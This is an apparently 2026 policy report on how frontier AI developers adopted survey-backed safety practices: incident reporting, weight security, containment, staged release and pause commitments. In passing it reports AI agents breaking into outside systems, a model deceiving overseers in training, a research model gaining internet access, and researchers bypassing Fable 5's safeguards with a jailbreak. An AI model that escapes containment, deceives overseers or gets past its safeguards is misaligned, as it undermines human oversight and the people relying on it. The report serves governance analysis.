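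There is hardly any evidence that rival developers warn each other about releases. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day in 2023, which Schuett and colleagues thought was probably not a coincidence. Developers have commercial reasons to keep launch dates secret. Civil society respondents supported such warnings least, with a mean score of zero, while lab staff and academics were mildly in favour.

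### Choice, law and exposure

Industry information sharing and early access for government institutes spread mostly by agreement. Registration of training runs has depended entirely on law, and it ended in the United States when the legal requirement ended. Incident reporting has a more mixed history. The EU and California introduced duties before any of the five developers had a regular public reporting system, but OpenAI's system covers many events that neither law would require it to report. Fried and Sabin report that Kai Chen, an OpenAI researcher, told Axios the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no disclosure standard. That is true, but the timing suggests that exposure by outsiders mattered at least as much. OpenAI promised its framework a day after the wiki report appeared and published it less than two weeks later.

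Outsiders are unlikely to expose most near misses. The agents in the Hugging Face and wiki cases left traces on other people's systems, but when a model tries to deceive its overseers during training, the traces are in the developer's own logs. The developer has to look for them and then decide to disclose what it finds. Aviation deals with this partly through incentives. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 offers no comparable protection, so a developer that voluntarily reports a near miss takes on legal and commercial risk for everyone else's benefit.

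Confidential reports may still help, because a regulator can investigate them and a rival that hears about a weakness can fix its own models. Wang and colleagues point out that companies sometimes lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments or other companies. A low score for these practices may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

### Adoption levels

Incident reporting counts here only if a company does it regularly, so an apology for a failure that users have already noticed is not enough. A published series of incident reports counts, because the survey statement gave an incident database as an example, so OpenAI reaches level 2 in 2026. It does not reach level 3, because the Australian documents confirm a single late report, not the practice as a whole. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI get level 1 for signing the safety chapter of the EU code, which includes incident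 reporting, and Meta gets 0.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach level 2 for industry sharing because they publish threat reports, while Meta reaches level 1 for signing the Forum's agreement. Early access for a government institute counts as notice before deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI reach level 3 for such notice because the institutes have confirmed their early access in published tests. Google DeepMind reaches level 2, and xAI reaches level 1 through the EU code. No developer has a level for registering training runs, because a legal duty alone is not public evidence that a company complies.

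An asterisk marks a practice that SB 53 requires at least in part, and a dagger marks one that the EU's AI Act requires at least in part.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | State in May 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents*† | 96.1% | No public statements | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 92.1% | Unclear | 1 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 |
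| Registering large training runs† | 78.4% | Unclear | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Notifying a government before deployment† | 72.5% | Unclear | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 42.1% | GPT-4 and Claude released on the same day | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

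## How well do developers protect their models from theft and escape?

OpenAI's published incidents mostly involved agents reaching computers they should not have accessed. Someone could also steal a model's weights, or the model could copy itself to another machine. Eight of the survey's statements concern these dangers. Almost all respondents (97.4%) wanted labs to have a plan for security incidents and to guard against espionage, and 88.2% wanted security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies. Between 77% and 84% wanted labs to run background checks, contain dangerous models, comply with security standards, track every copy of the weights, and have two people make critical decisions.

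Of the 51 respondents, 40 (78.4%) supported security standards. Support rises to 91% if the seven who answered "I don't know" are excluded. Schuett and colleagues thought the statement's examples, such as the international standard ISO 27001, might have been too specific.

All five developers promise in writing to protect their weights, but no outsider has publicly confirmed which attackers any of them could stop.

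### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Most safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges, staff look for signs of misuse, and the company can close a customer's account. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model elsewhere, without these safeguards. The copied model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo that with further training. The developer can't recall the copy or fix faults in it.

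Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its internal structure), which the weights may reveal.

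Developers have more than weights to protect. A rival could train its own model on a stolen model's outputs, or learn the research ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of these ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to guard because transferring such large files is noticeable and few people need to read them in full.

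### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and seizing a building by force. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures added at this level |
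|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats |
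| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a well-guarded data centre is little help if a less secure copy of the weights exists.

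The levels also show how much the survey's practices differ in difficulty. RAND expects monitoring of copies at SL2 and approval by several people at SL3, which companies can achieve with existing methods. Security that matches that of intelligence agencies is close to SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the level into requirements for AI data centres, was still in its first revision in 2026. The 88.2% of respondents who agreed that security should "eventually" match that of intelligence agencies were therefore supporting a goal that no company could meet at the time.

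RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They also disputed whether a company must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people at most. A company that follows the list for a given level has met a useful benchmark, but it may still misjudge which attackers it can stop.

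### Promises and disclosure

METR examined 12 safety frameworks in December 2025 and found measures to protect weights in all but that of the Korean company Naver. But in Wang and colleagues' earlier study of the White House commitments, the 16 companies scored an average of only 17% on protecting weights, their lowest result on any of the eight commitments. Eleven of them scored zero.

Wang and colleagues checked what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 against three criteria: cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who could access the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two. The average score implies that Google and Amazon each met one and Meta met none. One passage of the paper gives a different average, 22.9%, but this is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

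These findings are compatible because METR looked only for promises, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of particular measures. They also studied a different group of companies, a year earlier. Some of those companies hardly develop models, so they had little to protect. The four scored developers in the study averaged 42%, which is still low but much better than 17%.

A low score may also reflect limited disclosure rather than weak protection. A detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers, and Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency could undermine security. However, at least one company met each of their three indicators, so some disclosure is possible. A developer can name the attackers it wants to stop, the standard it follows and the firm that tests its defences, without describing its network.

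Admitting to weak security is more awkward, because a company that says it can stop only amateurs tells professional criminals that an attack is likely to work. An outside assessor could reduce this problem by checking the details in private and publishing only whether the company meets its target.

Secrecy can hide basic weaknesses as well as strong defences. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common, and did not name any companies. A developer that stores weights this way falls short of SL2.

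### What each developer aims at

The table below compares the developers' written targets. OpenAI's are from May 2026, and the others are from the frameworks METR quoted in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind uses levels based on RAND's, so the RAND equivalents for Anthropic and xAI are estimates.

| Developer | Written target | RAND level | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most attackers, including organised criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state programmes | About SL3, with gaps | Policy called for independent testing; no public result |
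| OpenAI | Layered controls, with no particular attacker named | Not stated | SOC 2 Type II evaluations of its security programme |
| Google DeepMind | Security that rises with a model's capabilities | SL2 to SL4 | No public result |
| Meta | Fewer people with access as risk rises | Not stated | No public result |
| xAI | Stop a "motivated non-state actor" | About SL3 | No public result |

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying the standard in the table and reported that access to weights needed two people's authorisation. Shortly before, it had narrowed the standard to exclude employees who already had access to systems that process weights. This is a significant gap, because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Anthropic's 2026 policy still requires tighter security at CB-1, although it links safeguards to thresholds more loosely.

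Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt this level. Google reasonably argues that one company's precautions achieve little if a thief can steal a similar model from a rival, but requiring the whole field to act also allows every developer to wait for the others.

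OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the most detail about current controls. OpenAI encrypts its weights, monitors and logs access to them, and requires approval by more than one person. It also has a response plan for cybersecurity incidents and aligns its security programme with ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period. This is better evidence than a promise, but the auditor tests the controls the company has described and doesn't test whether a state-sponsored team could get past them.

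OpenAI was less specific about how it would secure its most dangerous models. Its 2025 framework didn't define security measures for its highest threshold, "critical". OpenAI expected to add them in an update before any model reached that level. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's internal evaluations indicated an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had less time to define those measures than it seemed to have assumed when it wrote the framework.

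Meta promises strict access limits and protection against hacking for its riskiest models, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta cite cost to justify weaker security. xAI makes the boldest claim of the five. It says it has already adopted standards sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief, but it has published little to support this.

Two smaller companies have written down more ambitious goals. The Emirati company G42 says its highest security level should resist concerted theft attempts backed by state programmes, and the American startup Magic says it will eventually make theft extremely difficult even for states. Such promises require little of a company until it has a model dangerous enough to trigger them.

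The security appendix of the EU's code of practice fills some gaps in the frameworks by calling for background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, a register of every place where weights are stored, and sandboxes (isolated environments for running models). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that companies have sometimes weakened commitments without explaining why, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

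### Known leaks

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, less than two months before the survey began. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4's performance.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence of good security. RAND notes that most advanced hacking campaigns go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. Developers may not be legally required to report a theft either, since California's incident rules cover stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

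### Keeping a model in

The survey's statement on containment gave two examples, "boxing" (running a model in a restricted environment) and air-gapping (keeping its computers off any outside network). OpenAI has described the clearest changes in this area, all of them after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI was moving work that runs untrusted or model-written code into stronger sandboxes. It also changed the boundaries within its network so that breaking out of one task would not be enough for a model to reach the internet or internal systems. In September, a research model still gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The new boundaries may not have been fully in place by then, so the incident does not prove that they failed.

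OpenAI then removed the internet connection, a decision Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and security across the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a substantial change because a model in training can't attack a website it can't reach. This isolation may also make theft harder by leaving fewer routes out of the system.

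A model without internet access may still be connected to OpenAI's internal network, so this isolation is not necessarily an air gap. It also applies mainly during research. Once staff start using a model, the company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. Outsiders have not publicly confirmed how well the containment works.

The other four developers have published less about containing their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies typically described open research questions instead.

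### Adoption levels

A developer at level 1 has not disclosed its evidence, while the last column counts developers that have made no clear promise. The late-2026 levels are minimums because most of the frameworks' wording dates from December 2025. Schuett and colleagues did not discuss what labs were already doing in these areas, so there is no starting level for 2023.

Every developer except Meta signed the EU code's safety chapter, which earns level 1 for background checks, containment and tracking weights. OpenAI reaches level 2 on containment because of its November account. A security certificate counts only if the company says the programme behind it also protects model weights. OpenAI says this, so it reaches level 2 on standards. Requiring two people to approve access to weights earns level 1 for two-person control, although the survey statement also covered changes to training data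 and releases.

Google DeepMind's SL4 recommendation is conditional and does not commit the company to matching intelligence agencies. The low count for incident response plans probably reflects poor disclosure, because RAND expects a basic ability to respond to incidents even at SL1. An asterisk marks a practice that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require in general terms.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | No clear promise, late 2026 |
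|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident response plan | 97.4% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 4 |
| Protection against espionage* | 97.4% | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 |
| Two-person control of critical decisions | 84.2% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| Background checks | 81.6% | 4 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Containment of dangerous models | 80.4% | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 1 |
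| Compliance with security standards | 78.4% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 3 |
| Tracking copies of weights | 76.9% | 4 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 1 |

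## How do developers restrict release and use?

A developer that keeps its weights secure can still decide who uses the model and for what. In the 2023 survey, 98.0% of respondents wanted labs to put safety restrictions on use, and the same share wanted them to monitor how people use their systems. Support was 92.2% for staged deployment, 86.8% for checking customers' identities, and 84.3% for not open-sourcing powerful models unless the lab can show that doing so is safe. Fewer supported treating internal use like external release (77.8%), offering powerful models only through an interface the developer runs (76.5%), and avoiding jumps in capability (56.8%).

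Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict their models' most dangerous abilities and vet the people who want fuller access. Most of their customers still don't have to prove who they are. Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 involved nearly all of these practices, but the US government suspended the release.

### Releasing Mythos in stages

The survey described staged deployment as starting with a few applications and users, then expanding as confidence in the model's safety grows. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to organisations that could fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

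| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview for defensive security work, with up to $100 million in usage credits |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | Fable had filters on dangerous topics; Mythos had fewer |
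| 12 June | No customers | US order |
| 26 June | Some US organisations (Mythos 5) | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public (Fable 5) | An additional filter |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass vetting (Mythos 5.1) | Three levels of access |

For most of the organisations added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Others wanted access too, and according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. The survey statement does not cover who should get access first, though that choice decides whose software is protected earliest.

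On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could spot attacks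 spread over many requests. One respondent to the 2023 survey had proposed saving logs of this kind.

Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### The order to suspend access

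On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow findings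 would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine programming more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

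Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the flaw as minor. Its comparison with weaker models is still a good argument, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it yields only what other models already provide. The episode also exposed a gap in the survey statement on staged deployment, which doesn't specify whose confidence in the model should count. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

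### Was Mythos a jump in capability?

Taken literally, the survey statement against deploying models "much more capable than any existing models" applies to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described a leap in the model's hacking skills, and giving it to about 50 organisations is still deployment.

The statement gives no reason, but one obvious worry is that a sudden jump leaves everyone else no time to prepare. The restricted release partly addressed this by giving defenders the model two months before the public got anything similar, and the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so many of them were probably still unfixed when Fable 5 came out.

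Fable 5 is harder to judge. It was only about as capable as Mythos Preview, which was already in use. But *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first wide release from a much more powerful class of model. The filters largely kept the public from using the added capability for hacking and biology by having the older model answer instead. Fable 5 still had the underlying ability, so anyone who found a universal jailbreak would have gained all of it at once.

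On balance, Anthropic's actions in April went against the wording of the advice but served much of its purpose. Withholding the model longer would have given defenders more time, but perhaps not much more, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### Who gets fuller access

OpenAI chose a more open approach to vetting. A week after Anthropic announced its partners, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they verified their identities. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests.

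Individuals must pass a government ID check, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without a key go back to standard access.

Anthropic moved closer to this model in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

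- Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals on paid plans.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only.
- Specialized Access is also for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each new one in depth with the US government.

Anthropic considers what an applicant does, how well it protects its systems, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier of access, although individuals find many security flaws.

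Both companies apply these checks to a small part of their business, whereas the survey statement called for them before people could use powerful models. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a photo ID, and sometimes a selfie, in "a few use cases". Broader checks might not have kept Fable 5 online in June, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality.

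An identity check also gives little evidence of who uses an account later. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The risk of theft helps explain why OpenAI requires physical security keys and why Anthropic is making members of its lowest tier stop using simple access keys, which thieves can copy.

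### What monitoring finds

Anthropic and OpenAI publish misuse reports that give some idea of what their monitoring catches. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks in less than two years up to October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included covert influence campaigns, scams and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, which it said were only some of the accounts it banned in that period.

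Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and automated much of its work. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except one attempt to copy their abilities. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the public could use Fable for only about two months of the reporting period and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

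A developer that monitors only its own models can also miss parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some groups use different companies' models at different points in an operation. Someone whose request Claude refuses may try another model.

Models vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI held back some attacks, so these results don't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. It also did not test a Meta model.

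### Publishing the weights

Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, its developer can no longer enforce filters, bans or identity checks on people who run their own copies. Developers therefore need stronger evidence that a model is safe before they publish its weights.

Meta used to be the main American advocate of open release. It published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 with a paper describing attacks on the model by more than 350 people. A year later, it compared how people performed with and without Llama 3.1 on tasks related to hacking and to chemical and biological weapons, and reported no significant benefit to attackers. In April 2025, its documentation for Llama 4 gave conclusions about these dangers but few test results.

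Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 but kept its weights private. Meta had judged the model high-risk without safeguards, which gave the company a strong reason not to let people download it.

OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To estimate the worst that others could do with the larger of the two models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version stayed below OpenAI's "high" threshold in both areas, and outside experts reviewed the method. This is close to the practice in the survey statement, because OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn the model into as well as the model it was releasing.

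There is a serious case for open models. Researchers can examine and modify them without the developer's permission, and hospitals or governments can run them without sending anyone their data. Open models also keep a few companies from controlling who benefits from AI. A government order cut off Fable 5's customers, which could not have happened to people running their own copies. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

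That recommendation made sense for the models of the time, but the argument depends on how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do, which changes as models improve. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the demonstration behind the Fable order, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, publishes its models' weights. This weakens the case for restricting the abilities Fable showed in that demonstration, but it does not show that publishing the weights of a Mythos model would be safe.

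### Use inside the company

The survey's example of internal deployment was using models to write code, which in 2023 mostly meant an assistant that suggested lines to a programmer. Models now do much of the leading developers' own work, often as agents that run for hours with access to company systems. A flaw in such a model could affect the company's security or the training of the next model. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than public ones, as the agent behind the Medicare breach did.

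Staged release makes internal use more important, because a developer may keep using a model while delaying its launch. METR's pilot covered internal models at four companies, but most scrutiny still happens around public launches.

California's SB 53 covers part of this gap. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also describe how they review those risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. However, the law's most visible requirement, a public transparency report, applies only when a developer makes a model available to others.

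In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI's November account of its risk management describes such a step. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. It is too early to tell how often these reviews will delay or stop a model.

Google DeepMind extended its framework to some large internal deployments in September 2025. The June order on Fable 5 went further in one respect, because it applied equally to customers and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

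### Adoption levels

All five developers had at least a written commitment to safety restrictions by the end of 2025, and all five had working safeguards, however weak, in 2026. Monitoring counts if a developer publicly reports misuse it has found, as Google does. Identity checks count if a developer requires them for some of its most powerful capabilities. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI announced ID checks in April 2025, so OpenAI gets level 1 for that year.

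The rating for interface-only access depends on whether outsiders can download the developer's most capable model. Google DeepMind and xAI get no level on unsafe open-sourcing because they have released smaller or older models, and it is debatable whether these count as powerful. For internal use, OpenAI gets level 1 for its new review, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind get level 1 for their written policies. Anthropic gets level 0 on capability jumps because it slowed a jump but did not avoid it.

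The last column counts developers with no assigned level, so the counts for both dates are minimums. An asterisk marks a practice that SB 53 requires at least in part.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Not scored, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restrictions on use | 98.0% | 3 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring of use | 98.0% | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 2 |
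| Staged deployment | 92.2% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 |
| Customer identity checks | 86.8% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 84.3% | 1 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 2 |
| Treating internal use like external release* | 77.8% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 |
| Access only through the developer's interface | 76.5% | 0 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding capability jumps | 56.8% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 |

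## Would a developer stop, and who inside it could decide to?

Seven of the survey's statements concern what a lab should do when continuing to develop models becomes too dangerous, and who should decide. Almost all respondents (96.1%) wanted labs to have an emergency response plan, and 92.2% wanted them to pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Large majorities wanted a public account of how labs make high-stakes decisions (86.8%), an internal audit team (86.3%), a board risk committee (81.1%) and a chief risk officer (78.9%). Only 56.9% supported enterprise risk management, but 25.5% answered "I don't know".

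In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the industry's best-known promise to pause. Later that year OpenAI halted frontier training twice, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. At both companies, executives usually don't have to ask the board before deciding whether to stop.

### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment was more precise than the survey statement because it tied the pause to a dangerous capability combined with a missing safeguard.

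The promise always had exceptions, and later versions widened them.

| Version | What would make Anthropic stop | How competitors matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model reaches the next level before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic could loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A model reaches a threshold without the required safeguards | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
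| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two specific scenarios, both involving a "highly capable" model | Both scenarios depend on what competitors are doing |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (since April 2026) | The same two scenarios, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language.

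The two remaining commitments to delay work as follows:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

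Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most. They apply when Anthropic would lose least by stopping, because it is either well ahead or only catching up with its rivals' safeguards. "Highly capable" also means past the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic judges that none of its models has crossed it.

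In the current text, Anthropic adds that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which permits a pause but does not require one.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a harder goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing its results with those of its bug bounty participants. These goals may well make the models safer, but missing one would not stop Anthropic from training the next model.

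### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger depends on every developer, not just one. It wrote in version 3.0 that if it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, reported feeling enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

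Karnofsky also argued that evidence about danger can stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its AI helping novices make weapons was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might not persuade others to follow, and could appear to have raised a false alarm.

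Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and he wished the first version had not created that impression.

### Was the change justified?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index accused Anthropic of a "moving goalpost". The timing supports them, because Anthropic dropped the rule when it was becoming likely to matter. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the required security by then without a pause or something close to it.

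Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can pull the industry towards better practices, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. That harm would outweigh the benefit if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate".

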